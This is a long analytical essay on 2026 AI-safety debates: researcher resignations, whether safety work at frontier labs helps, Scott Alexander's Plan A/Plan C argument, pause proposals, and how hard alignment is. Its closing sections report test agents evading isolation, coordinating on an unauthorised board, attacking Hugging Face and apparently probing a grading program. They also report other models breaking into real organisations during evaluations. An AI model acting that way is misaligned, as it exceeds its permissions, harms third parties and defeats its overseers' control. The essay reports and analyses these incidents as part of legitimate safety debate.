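In interviews Coxon was kinder to Anthropic than the thread suggests. He told WIRED that it was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI and that he didn't think it was currently cutting corners on safety (Gonzales 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Quits*). But he worried about what competition would do to it later. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners", he said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and he thought excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead.

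Coxon had concluded that, without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms humans across many tasks. On that view, Anthropic can be the most responsible company in the field, and careful at every step, and still be irresponsible for taking part.

Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "Jacob is correct here" and gave his estimate of more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but wrote that the company still had no plan for aligning a superintelligence and that it wasn't clear it would find one. He later clarified that he thought present models posed a low risk. He worried about a superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which he said was happening faster than the company had thought.

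Two more Anthropic researchers backed Coxon's account. Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Nolan reports that Marks also said nobody yet knows how to align AI reliably, and that current techniques can only "nudge AIs towards better behavior". Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

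The writer Cal Newport was more shocked by these replies than by the resignation, and titled his response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*. "Threatened" is unfair to Hubinger, who was warning people and presumably doesn't want the outcome he described. But Newport was right that the replies raise the harder moral question, because the people who agreed with Coxon were still working on the technology after he had stopped.

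Other critics thought Coxon had given the public too few specifics. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complained that he supplied no documents, no examples of managers ignoring warnings and no legislation to support. She quotes the journalist Ian Krietzberg, who said Coxon was "not blowing the whistle on either OpenAI or Anthropic". Krietzberg has a point, since Coxon offered no evidence of wrongdoing at Anthropic and said he had seen no compromise on safety there. His testimony is good evidence of what his colleagues believed, but it adds little about how they behaved. Forlini is less fair in implying that he proposed nothing, since the thread mentioned agreements between companies and a temporary ban.

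### Does quitting work?

Coxon's warning reached many more people than earlier warnings like it. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that the post passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's, on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, drew about 1 million in its first 48 hours. These counts cover different lengths of time, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

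Seniority doesn't explain it either. Leike had been a leader of OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence and Sharma had led Anthropic's safeguards research team, while Coxon had been a researcher at Anthropic for four months.

The most specific accusation did not spread the furthest either. Leike criticized his employer's conduct, writing that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril", but from a series of crises, not just AI. Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* also quotes him on "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" at Anthropic. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's, but Leike was complaining about one company, and he soon joined Anthropic. Coxon had also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, but later gave up on both companies.

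The timing was different by September 2026 because the public had read about AI agents breaking into a real company and opposition to data centres had become widespread. Lichtenberg also considers a less flattering explanation, the "availability cascade" described by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it. A cascade can spread true claims as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right.

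Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence. A month later Coxon testified to the New York City Council at its Speaker's request, alongside others who had recently left Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He told the council he thought humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path.

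It is harder to show that he changed what anyone did. He resigned the week after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI. Later that month Amodei called for slower progress, but he gave recursive self-improvement and the Hugging Face attack as his reasons. More than 1,100 employees of frontier companies had already signed a letter in July asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Neither company stopped building, and Anthropic sold shares to the public in November.

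Three resignations are too few to separate the effect of quitting from the effect of timing, but they do show that quitting doesn't reliably win a large audience, even for someone senior with a specific complaint. Coxon also had Hubinger's public backing, which Lichtenberg lists first among the concrete differences from earlier cases. That backing carried weight because Hubinger still ran alignment research at the company, so part of the success of Coxon's exit was due to people who stayed.

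Resignations might also work by depriving companies of labour. Losing one researcher makes little difference to a large company, but the loss would matter if enough specialists left together and didn't join a competitor. When Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic, he strengthened a rival and didn't reduce the industry's supply of labour.

### Safety work inside the companies

Coxon went further than many critics of the companies when he said that even a safety job felt complicit. A common compromise is to refuse work that makes models more capable but accept work that makes them safer. Ellen (2024) rejects this compromise in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* and expects safety work at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic to do more harm than good.

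Ellen objects partly because safety researchers lend the companies credibility. Looking serious about safety helps a company recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and attract customers. Ellen calls this "safety-washing". Safety research also improves products, since techniques for inspecting a model or making it follow instructions help a company sell it. Findings about dangerous abilities may also give other developers ideas. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, grew partly out of safety research and helped make ChatGPT pleasant enough for millions of people to use.

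Ellen thinks safety staff also have less freedom than they expect. Managers can move them to other work, and long hours among well-paid colleagues make it hard to keep an independent view. Engineers keep making the systems larger and connecting them to more of the outside world, so Ellen doubts that researchers trying to contain them can ever catch up.

The argument about talent led to a dispute with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism. It listed jobs at the companies as "handpicked", including some engineering posts unrelated to safety. Ellen, who would "rather see less talented sketchy-looking people join the AGI labs", complained that many readers would click straight through to the application and never see the organisation's warnings. Ellen argued that if 80,000 Hours stopped recommending the jobs and said why, a whole community might start trying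 to restrict the companies instead of joining them.

A staff member at 80,000 Hours disagreed, replying that working at one of these companies, even outside safety, could be the best career step for some readers. In its published advice, the organisation said that a leading but careful AI project "could be a huge force for good", but it also urged an "enormous amount of care" before joining an organisation that might do great harm. 80,000 Hours removed one of the jobs that Ellen had flagged.

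One commenter on Ellen's post argued for staying. If a safety-minded person turns down a job, the commenter said, someone less skilled and less worried will take it, and the safety-washing will go on anyway. The beliefs of an organisation's members also tend to converge, so if some staff argue persuasively that AI could kill everyone, the rest are more likely to end up believing it. The commenter thought this applied even to jobs improving the models, because an engineer may see developments that the safety team doesn't, and colleagues may find a worried engineer harder to dismiss than a member of that team.

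Access to the models is another reason to stay, and it is also one of Amodei's reasons for building them. The companies have published useful research that relied on this access. But a researcher who finds something important may have signed an agreement not to take it elsewhere, and if the finding also makes models more capable, the company will use it for that too.

Supporters of staying also hope that insiders will raise the alarm when it matters. Ellen's commenter thought nobody had done so yet because the models weren't dangerous, and expected people to risk their careers once the models were. Ellen replied that waiting until the companies were close to disaster would leave almost no margin for safety. Companies may also keep the most alarming information to a few senior people, and someone who has gone public once is unlikely to see such information again. There may be no single event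 that outsiders recognise as the moment of danger, and Forlini's complaint about Coxon shows how people react to a warning when no such event has happened.

An invented example shows how a small difference can change the answer. Suppose a safety researcher's work raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.01 percentage points but also brings superintelligence forward by one day. If each extra year of preparation would have raised that chance by five points, losing a day lowers it by about 0.014 points, and the researcher has done net harm. If the work brings superintelligence forward by only half a day, the researcher has done net good. Nobody can measure either effect this precisely, so each side tends to fall back on its general view of the companies.

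Whether someone should stay depends on the job. The case for staying looks weakest for someone improving pretraining, as Coxon was, because that work mainly makes models more capable. It looks better for someone whose research helps developers everywhere and who would say publicly that it isn't enough. Hubinger's reply was nearly the opposite of safety-washing, since he told potential recruits and customers that his employer had no plan for the central problem. But his candour may have made Anthropic look more trustworthy, so Ellen could reasonably claim that even this helped the company.

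### Money and independence

In 2023 Ellen warned 80,000 Hours against trusting career advice from researchers paid or funded by technology companies. Most people in the debate over whether to quit or stay have some stake in its outcome. A safety researcher at a company has a well-paid and interesting job to lose, while a campaigner outside may depend on donors who want to hear that the companies are reckless.

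Safety organisations can have a conflict of interest even if they take no money from AI companies. A few wealthy donors have provided much of the field's funding, and some have invested in the companies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led a large funding round for Anthropic in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, took part in it. A group that relies on such a donor might hesitate to campaign for something that would make the donor's shares worthless.

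A funding link doesn't prove that the money changed anyone's position. The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, both of which were bad for an investor in Anthropic. Fairer tests are whether an organisation discloses the connection and whether it has ever taken a position that would cost its funders money.

Anthropic's staff have a more direct interest. The company's stock-market listing in November 2026 valued it at $1.5 trillion, and it ended its first day of trading at $1.3 trillion, according to The Standard. Employees with shares can now easily estimate how much they would lose if the company's value fell, which may discourage some from arguing for a halt. The listing could also make it easier to leave, because employees who have sold their shares, once the company's rules allow it, no longer need Anthropic to succeed.

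Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his equity would have vested, or become his to keep. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Forlini thought that leaving without the equity protected Coxon from the charge of profiting from the technology he condemned. But Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, which he had also accused of gambling with people's lives. At Stanford in November he called that stake "blood money" and said he was keeping it because "I like money, bro". After some ridicule he promised to give its whole value to AI safety organisations.

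The pledge answers most of the personal criticism. It also creates a small version of the conflict Ellen worried about, because the organisations he chooses will receive more if OpenAI's value rises before he sells.

### Protest and a wider movement

Coxon told AFP in November that slowing the companies was "a political problem now, not a technical problem". He spoke outside Anthropic's headquarters, where protesters were calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement. That is a narrower demand than a halt to all frontier training, and a company could meet it and still sell its current models.

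Such protests have been small. Transformer estimates that the one in March, also outside Anthropic's office, drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Most were men and nearly all were white, and many of their signs would have meant little to a passer-by.

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. He was reportedly carrying a list of other AI executives' names and home addresses. He had written online about existential risk from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. Within 48 hours police arrested two other people, reportedly unconnected to him, over shots fired at the same house, then released them pending investigation.

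PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". People who work on AI also quickly condemned the attack, although some strangers on social media celebrated it. Transformer points out that a radicalised person who expects superintelligence to kill everyone might see burning down an executive's house as the lesser evil. But the moral case against the companies doesn't support that reasoning. The objection is to people risking others' lives because they trust their own judgement about what will save the world, and an arsonist does the same. An attack on one executive also could not bring about the halt that PauseAI and MIRI want, which governments would enforce on every developer.

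Transformer argues that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of warning people about extinction before building a movement through which they could act. One attack is weak evidence for this, and the suspect had already found a campaigning organisation to talk to. There is better support for the wider complaint that AI safety has been too insular. For years researchers, executives and policymakers argued about existential risk largely among themselves, partly because they feared that publicity would start a race.

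A broader movement would begin with what already worries people, such as jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that people feel these things now, which "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Many safety advocates have feared that such concerns would push existential risk out of legislation. Transformer argues that these concerns may instead lead lawmakers to consider it, and that the advocates would have to give up some control over the message.

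Opposition to data centres shows what such an alliance might gain. Lichtenberg cites a count showing that local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. These campaigns affect the same resources that Krueger wants governments to control, although he wants a worldwide limit and a town can only refuse its own site. The motives also differ. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 77 percent of respondents worried about higher electricity rates, and a company could satisfy many of them by paying for its own power or building somewhere else.

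## The case for seeking a worldwide pause while careful companies keep building

Scott Alexander wants a worldwide pause, and he wants the more careful companies to keep building until there is one. In *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), he defends this position against people on his own side who want companies and researchers to stop now. He defines SURA, his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", as the view that stopping unilaterally and raising awareness is the only ethical course, with no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway.

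As Alexander describes the view, a company that takes alignment seriously must stop even if it expects its rivals to race on. On this view, its worried employees should quit, whether they work on capabilities or alignment, even if they think their employer is morally better than its competitors. A country that takes alignment seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if another country, such as China, keeps going.

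### Plan A and Plan C

Alexander sorts the alternatives into two broad plans. Plan A is to work for a global pause, which he hopes would last decades. People could use the time to research alignment or ways of raising human intelligence, or to strengthen the pause until it could last indefinitely.

Plan C is for a world where nobody gets a global pause in time. The careful companies race until their AI is on the brink of superintelligence. They then pause together to work on alignment for as long as their joint lead over the nearest careless company allows, which Alexander calls "burning the lead". Just before the careless company would overtake them, they release a superintelligence that they hope is aligned. Alexander would save the pause for the last moment so that alignment researchers could work with the most advanced AIs. He admits the plan is dangerous, but finds it hard to think of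 a better one for a world without a global pause.

CA23 attributes a similar strategy to Anthropic as its real aim, whereas Alexander sees it only as a fallback. He says most people in AI safety prepared for Plan C until about 2023 because they thought a global pause was unlikely. After ChatGPT alerted the public, the community put more effort into Plan A, which he thinks was right. But he thinks this shift has now gone too far, so that newer members see Plan C as an accelerationist plot and older ones treat it as long since debunked.

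Alexander opposes careful companies stopping alone because Plan C depends on them being as far ahead as possible, having good alignment teams, and actually spending their lead on safety when the time comes. A company that stops gives up its lead. If its alignment researchers quit, its team gets worse and it loses the people most likely to insist on spending the lead on safety. Educating politicians or developing ways to verify a treaty would help Plan A without doing this damage. So he mainly objects to people who would sacrifice Plan C for a tiny increase in the chance of Plan A, or for none.

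### What a worldwide pause would require

The lettered plans come from *AI 2040*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project. Alexander's Plan A combines their Plans A, S and "Other". His Plan C combines their Plans B, C+, C and roughly D, so it covers different situations, from one careful company with a six-month lead to two such companies with a joint lead of two months.

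In July 2026, *Introducing Plan A*, a post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, presented the project's preferred plan as a wish list, not a prediction. The plan runs year by year to 2040 and assumes that the American government makes only good choices while everyone else behaves as they naturally would, including trying to thwart America when it suits them. It depends on a joint system of AI regulation with China. Alexander isn't a neutral reviewer, because he wrote parts of the plan, though he is not listed as a co-author.

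China and the United States would not have to trust each other, because each would know where all the AI chips were. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* lists the rules. Chip factories, chip buyers and the data centres that house the chips would all register with their government and accept inspections. Anyone reselling chips would need permission. Data centres that train AI would publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and there would have to be a way to prove that they were running the code they claimed. Eventually the chips would carry software that let either country stop them at any time.

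Critics called the chip rules Orwellian. Alexander replies that America already regulates addictive medicines such as Xanax in much the same way, and a month's supply still costs about $14. He guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few percent. The comparison is fair for registration and inspection, but no pharmacy has to let a foreign government shut it down. Politicians in both countries would probably find that much harder to accept than registration and inspection.

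A pause might also turn out badly. In the discussion under *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a commenter who was working mainly on international coordination listed reasons why others might hesitate. A pause could become less stable the longer it lasted, and its bureaucracy could make it harder to do anything sensible with AI. Governments might also refuse a serious pause until they had seen a frightening demonstration, and producing one would require advanced AI. If so, even a supporter of Plan A has some reason to keep careful companies near the front.

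### Does anyone hold the view he attacks?

Mowshowitz replied within days that there is no consensus in favour of SURA. He thinks even a weaker version, with some kind of fallback, is a minority position and the full version is rare. The best-known campaigners' positions support his claim, since MIRI, PauseAI and Krueger all want governments to stop everyone. But people can promote SURA in practice without believing all of it. Someone who urges every worried researcher to quit, and never mentions what the companies will do without them, is recommending roughly what Alexander describes.

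Mowshowitz agrees that a worldwide pause is the best outcome but probably won't happen, and that many of the futures in which humanity survives therefore involve Plan C. He calls this Alexander's strongest point. He also agrees that carrying out SURA in full would harm Plan C. But he doubts that one more resignation or call to stop does any harm, and he expects reasonable versions of SURA to help Plan A and probably Plan C as well.

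Wiblin suggests in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that loud objections and occasional public resignations can make a company behave better. Companies fear that their staff will decide they are the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and recruit talent. If so, this pressure might also help Plan C by making a company more likely to give up its lead when the time comes. But the threat of resignation works only while the company still employs people who might leave, so this is an argument for some resignations, not for everyone to leave at once.

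Mowshowitz thinks quitting while raising the alarm obviously helps the campaign for a pause. Coxon's resignation won politicians' attention, but there is less evidence that it changed policy.

*Plan 1 and Plan 2* claims, without giving figures, that much more funding goes into making a race end well than into stopping it. If so, an extra donation to the campaign for a pause may do more good, even if the donor thinks a pause is unlikely. A person can therefore agree with Alexander about how the whole community should divide its effort and still work only on Plan A.

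### Betting on a short lead

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks Plan C is reckless. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reprints, Alexander put his p(doom) at 25 percent and said that "a really good Plan C+" had at least a 90 percent chance of working. Habryka called it "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve alignment unilaterally with a lead of 6 to 12 months. He also objected to a few friends building "the machine gods" and betting everything on the result.

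Alexander explained that he reached 90 percent by cutting his usual 25 percent chance of disaster by a little more than half, because a really good Plan C would be much better than what he expects in real life. The figure is therefore a rough adjustment to his p(doom). It isn't based on a separate estimate of how hard alignment is, and it isn't a forecast for the race as the companies are now running it. Even the lead that Habryka mocked may be generous, since Amodei claims only that Anthropic led by several months in early 2026.

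Mowshowitz is less certain than Habryka that the plan would fail. He agrees with Alexander that success would mean researchers combining enough stopgaps to keep AI under control until it can do the alignment research itself. But he thinks the companies would very likely botch this at their present standard of work, even if it were possible.

Habryka's alternative is dangerous too. He said people should be willing to risk war if a foreign company was working towards superintelligence. Alexander answered that this would matter only in the small fraction of cases where the American government takes alignment seriously and China does not. Alexander may be right, but any pause needs a way to deal with a country that refuses to join, and threatening war could itself lead to disaster.

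Other critics object more to the plan's morality than to its chance of success. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, says Plan C and an openly nationalistic race for dominance are "basically the exact same thing", because in both, people who consider themselves the good guys hurry to build a dangerous technology before the bad guys do. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, applies a rule he learned partly from Alexander's older essays, that people should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. In those essays, Alexander preferred argument to force because argument works better for people who are right, while force works equally well for anyone. Racing is more like force, because a reckless developer can do it as well as a careful one and give the same excuse.

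The two plans do differ at the end, because a company following Plan C would halt just before reaching superintelligence. Alexander would also gladly give up Plan C in exchange for a worldwide pause. But until the company halts, it looks like any other company in the race, and its rivals have only its word that it will stop. Vitalik is right that this makes the plan hard to generalise. If a Chinese company announced that it would race ahead and then pause to make its superintelligence safe, few Americans would feel reassured.

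### How much would stopping have to help?

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on each side's assumptions. Suppose a worldwide pause has a 20 percent chance of happening, and humanity has a 95 percent chance of surviving if it does. Without a pause, the chance of survival is 70 percent if the careful companies are still competing and 60 percent if they have quit.

If the careful companies stay, the chance of survival is 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 70, or 75 percent. If they quit without making a pause any more likely, it falls to 67 percent. Quitting therefore improves the odds of survival only if it raises the chance of a pause by more than about 23 percentage points, from 20 percent to about 43 percent.

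Now suppose that alignment is much harder, so that the chance of survival without a pause is only 10 percent if the careful companies compete and 8 percent if they have quit. Staying gives an overall survival chance of 27 percent. Stopping matches that if it raises the chance of a pause by about 2 points, to about 22 percent.

In general, the increase that stopping must bring is

(1 − q) × (c − d) ÷ (s − d)

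where q is the chance of a pause if the careful companies stay, s is the chance of survival with a pause, and c and d are the chances of survival without one, with the careful companies competing and with them gone. The table keeps q at 20 percent and s at 95 percent.

| Survival without a pause, careful companies competing | Survival without a pause, careful companies gone | Increase in the chance of a pause needed |
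|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 69 points |
| 70% | 60% | 23 points |
| 70% | 68% | 6 points |
| 20% | 10% | 9 points |
| 10% | 8% | 2 points |

The top row uses Alexander's 90 percent for a really good Plan C. Anyone who accepted that row's numbers would want the careful companies to stay in almost any circumstances. The other rows show that pessimism about alignment explains only part of the disagreement. If careful companies always improve the odds by 10 points, moving from 70 percent to 20 percent lowers the requirement from 23 points to 9. It falls to 2 only for someone who also thinks careful companies make very little difference. So an optimist about alignment could still favour stopping if they thought Anthropic was no more likely than its rivals to get it right.

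The table assumes that the careful companies all stay or all leave. One employee's resignation would barely change either the chance of a pause or the chance of surviving the race, and whether it is worthwhile depends on the ratio of those two effects. Suppose a resignation raises the chance of a pause by 0.01 percentage points. If the chance of surviving the race is 70 percent, resigning is worthwhile as long as it lowers that chance by less than about 0.003 points. If the chance is only 10 percent, the limit rises to about 0.011 points. The first few resignations may draw most of the attention while removing very little talent, so Mowshowitz can defend them without wanting every careful company to close.

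### Morality, time and other omissions

The calculation covers only the chance of survival. Someone who thinks it is wrong to build something that might kill everyone won't change their mind just because stopping falls a few points short of breaking even. Mowshowitz says he is not a deontologist (a person who judges some acts wrong whatever their results), but he still calls racing "rather deontologically evil". He accepts that the benefits might sometimes justify racing, and asks only that people not pretend it is innocent.

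Alexander tries to weaken this objection by comparing working on frontier AI to using it, since customers support the companies too. Mowshowitz is "pretty appalled" by the comparison. One person's subscription barely affects a company, whereas a researcher may spend every working day making its models more powerful. He also thinks the comparison revives the excuse that someone else will do the harm anyway, which he rejects completely.

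The example also assumes that the race would go just as fast after the careful companies left. If their departure slowed it, researchers would have more time for alignment. Suppose the extra time raised the chance of survival without those companies from 60 percent to 65. Stopping would then need to add only 13 points to the chance of a pause, instead of 23. If the extra time raised the chance of survival to 70 percent, stopping would not need to make a pause any more likely. Some gain is plausible because Chinese companies rely on American progress. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States might be able to regulate without an agreement with China, which is close to the national version of SURA that Alexander rejects.

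Other omissions favour Alexander. If a long pause were unstable, and survival under it were 80 percent instead of 95, stopping would have to add 40 points to the chance of a pause in the first example. The companies may also affect that chance by continuing to build. A leading company that asks for a pause could persuade its government, although its rapid progress might convince China that America does not intend to stop.

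### A pause the company can reverse

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, thinks Alexander made the choice look starker than it is. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) says Alexander attacks a strawman and admits it late in his essay. In the pause Irving describes, a frontier company announces that it has stopped capability research, or at least its frontier training runs. It keeps its staff and moves them to alignment and product work. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, then works with other companies and countries to improve the definition. If nobody else pauses, it resumes training.

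This would give up much less than leaving the race for good. In the example, suppose a failed attempt lowered the chance of survival without a pause from 70 percent to 68 percent because the company lost part of its lead. The attempt would then be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a worldwide pause by 6 percentage points, as the table's third row shows.

Irving also disputes that companies would find it easier to promise a pause on condition that others join. A company that made such a promise would have to decide, from ambiguous evidence, whether its rivals had stopped or were about to. He says companies don't tend to act on such evidence, whereas any company can stop its own training. But his proposal doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because a company that paused would still have to judge, before resuming, whether its rivals had followed. Rivals who expected it to resume could also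 wait for that instead of pausing.

### Asking everyone to stop together

Seven months before *Against SURA*, Alexander complained about opponents of a pause who treated every proposal as unilateral. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is an invented dialogue in which a supporter keeps proposing an enforceable agreement with China and the opponent keeps replying that America can't stop alone. The supporter argues that China has more to gain from a pause because it is losing the race. The agreement would cover only the training of new models, so people could keep using existing chatbots. The governments could agree on a red line that would start the pause and green lines for ending it. Some readers thought Alexander was being unfair. In *Open Thread 427*, he replied that there are good objections to a pause, but that public debate has mostly failed to reach them.

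At a protest that went to Anthropic's office on 21 March 2026, campaigners asked each AI company to commit to stopping AI research if every other AI company in the world agreed to do the same. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424*, published shortly beforehand, Hassabis of Google DeepMind had informally agreed to something like this in principle, so the protesters left his company alone. Anthropic had expressed interest, but its new Responsible Scaling Policy stopped short of an explicit commitment. Alexander mentioned no answer from OpenAI or xAI. He thought the request was reasonable, but success was so unlikely that the protest would do more to raise awareness than to bring about a pause.

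A pledge like this addresses the problem that Rodriguez describes, in which every company may want to slow down but none wants to go first. Because one refusal anywhere in the world releases all the others, a company that never expected to stop could sign without risk. The pledge would be most useful after most of the large companies had signed, because governments and the public could then see which ones had not. Hassabis's informal agreement doesn't yet achieve much of this, since it names no deadline and no way to check that the others have stopped.

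The employees' letter of July 2026 was more modest. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) was signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic; and John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines.

The letter warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than people can understand or control them. It says that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

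Someone who wants a pause now could fairly say that the letter asks too little. The signatories want governments to be able to slow AI down, but they don't say when that should happen. They ask nothing of their own employers and can carry on working as before. Schulman comes closest to this criticism. In a comment beside his signature, he says he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. The signatories could also have asked every company to accept the protesters' pledge, which would have followed from what they say about competition.

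The narrower request has a good defence. A worldwide pause needs ways to inspect data centres and verify training runs, and these will take time to develop. If governments wait to develop them until they want a pause, they might be unable to enforce it. A more demanding letter would probably also have lost some of its most senior signatories. People who disagree about whether to pause at all could sign this one, so it is useful for getting the tools built, but the signatures are poor evidence that the signatories support a pause.

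By the end of November, the companies' leaders were suggesting limits of their own. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Amodei suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. These limits would only slow the race, while some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to stop training new models entirely. Anthropic had meanwhile taken a very limited pause, delaying pretraining of its next model by six weeks without waiting for its rivals to agree to a pause.

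## How hard alignment is, and how rivals respond to a careful company

Whether careful companies should stop building AI depends heavily on humanity's chance of surviving a race and on how far that chance falls if they leave it. The first depends mostly on how hard alignment is, and the second depends partly on how rivals react to a careful company. People who share every moral view can still disagree about whether to build or stop because they disagree about these facts.

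### Careful engineering or a single attempt

Amodei thinks good engineering can solve alignment, with the lessons of each model making the next one safer. On this view, an accident comes from carelessness or from a flawed method, which engineers can improve as they would change a plane after a crash.

Scott Alexander is also fairly optimistic, but for a different reason. According to Mowshowitz, he believes that AI models inherit virtue by learning to imitate humans. Mowshowitz calls this misleading at best, since it implies that a model is virtuous until developers "corrupt" it with later training that rewards correct answers. A model trained on human writing also learns to imitate liars and bullies. Still, if Alexander is even roughly right, developers mainly have to avoid ruining decent values, which should be easier than creating them from nothing.

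Yudkowsky and Soares think that very few of the goals an AI could have would be safe, and that developers must give it one of those on the first try. They mean the first attempt at aligning a system that could stop people from correcting it, which would come after many attempts on weaker systems. Methods that worked on weaker systems may fail on that one because it would have new abilities, such as behaving well until nobody can switch it off. Yudkowsky has also published a long list of other ways to fail, all of which developers would have to avoid at once.

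The main disagreement is over whether lessons from weak AI systems carry over to strong ones. Optimists can accept that developers get only one attempt to align the first dangerous system, but argue that it will be only slightly more capable than the model before it, so methods that worked on the earlier model will probably still work. Pessimists answer that even a small increase in capability is enough to make those methods fail if it makes the AI just capable enough to resist its developers. Both should worry more if capabilities advance quickly, because developers will have less time to study each model before the next arrives.

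Mowshowitz isn't sure who is right. He thinks someone could reasonably put the chance of doom at 90 percent without accepting all of Yudkowsky's argument. One reason is that he doubts humanity has a workable plan for superintelligent AIs, even aligned ones.

### Leaving the alignment research to AI

Many people who doubt that humans can solve alignment in time, including Alexander, hope that AI will do much of the work. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he says he would ask how far alignment would resist "10,000 copies of GPT-6 working for a subjective century", rather than whether it is easy or hard. He was assuming that major new generations of AI would arrive months apart for about a year, before any period in which they arrive days apart. During that year, companies could put their newest models to work on alignment.

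A century of research is useful only if people can tell which results are right. Researchers can test an AI's idea for making models better at mathematics by training a model that way and giving it a mathematics test. They have no equally good way to test beforehand whether an idea will keep a superintelligence obedient after nobody can correct it. For this reason, Yudkowsky's followers expect AI researchers to miss something essential. Their opponents can reply that checking an idea is usually easier than having it, and that some alignment work is quite testable. For example, researchers can plant a hidden flaw in a model and see whether an AI's new method finds it.

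The companies' own figures show AI doing a growing share of research, though far from all of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13 to 35 percent. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25 percent of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI says humans remain central to the research.

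These tasks cover AI research in general, so the results are only weak evidence about alignment. Mowshowitz reported in November that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If that is typical, AI may speed up capabilities research sooner than safety research. OpenAI's researchers still work on safety themselves rather than leaving it to the company's agents, and the weeks of work they recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September.

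### The attack on Hugging Face

Both sides cite the incident that changed Amodei's mind about pacing. The main independent account comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models and published its investigation on 26 August. In July, OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents on cybersecurity tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR found that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to The New Indian Express, some sacrificed copies of themselves so that the group could succeed. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grading program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

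This is roughly what Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. OpenAI trained the agents to succeed at tasks, and they tried to succeed by attacking another company, which their developers hadn't intended and wouldn't have allowed.

Amodei can also explain the attack. OpenAI's barriers failed, it was asking the agents to practise hacking, and it noticed too late what they were doing. Better barriers and monitoring might have prevented the attack. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it was able to contain the agents, which were nowhere near capable enough to resist.

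Both sides expect accidents like this from today's AI, so the attack does little to show which is right. A better test would be whether the same tendency comes back in more capable models after developers have tried to train it out. But the timing counts against relying on quick corrections. The attack took place on 11–13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. OpenAI didn't realise that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

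Anthropic has had a similar argument about its own models, which broke into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. According to a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, reprinted by Mowshowitz, the company told Congress in a letter that these incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back. The misconfiguration explains how the models could reach real targets, but unless the models thought those targets were part of the test, it doesn't fully explain why they attacked them.

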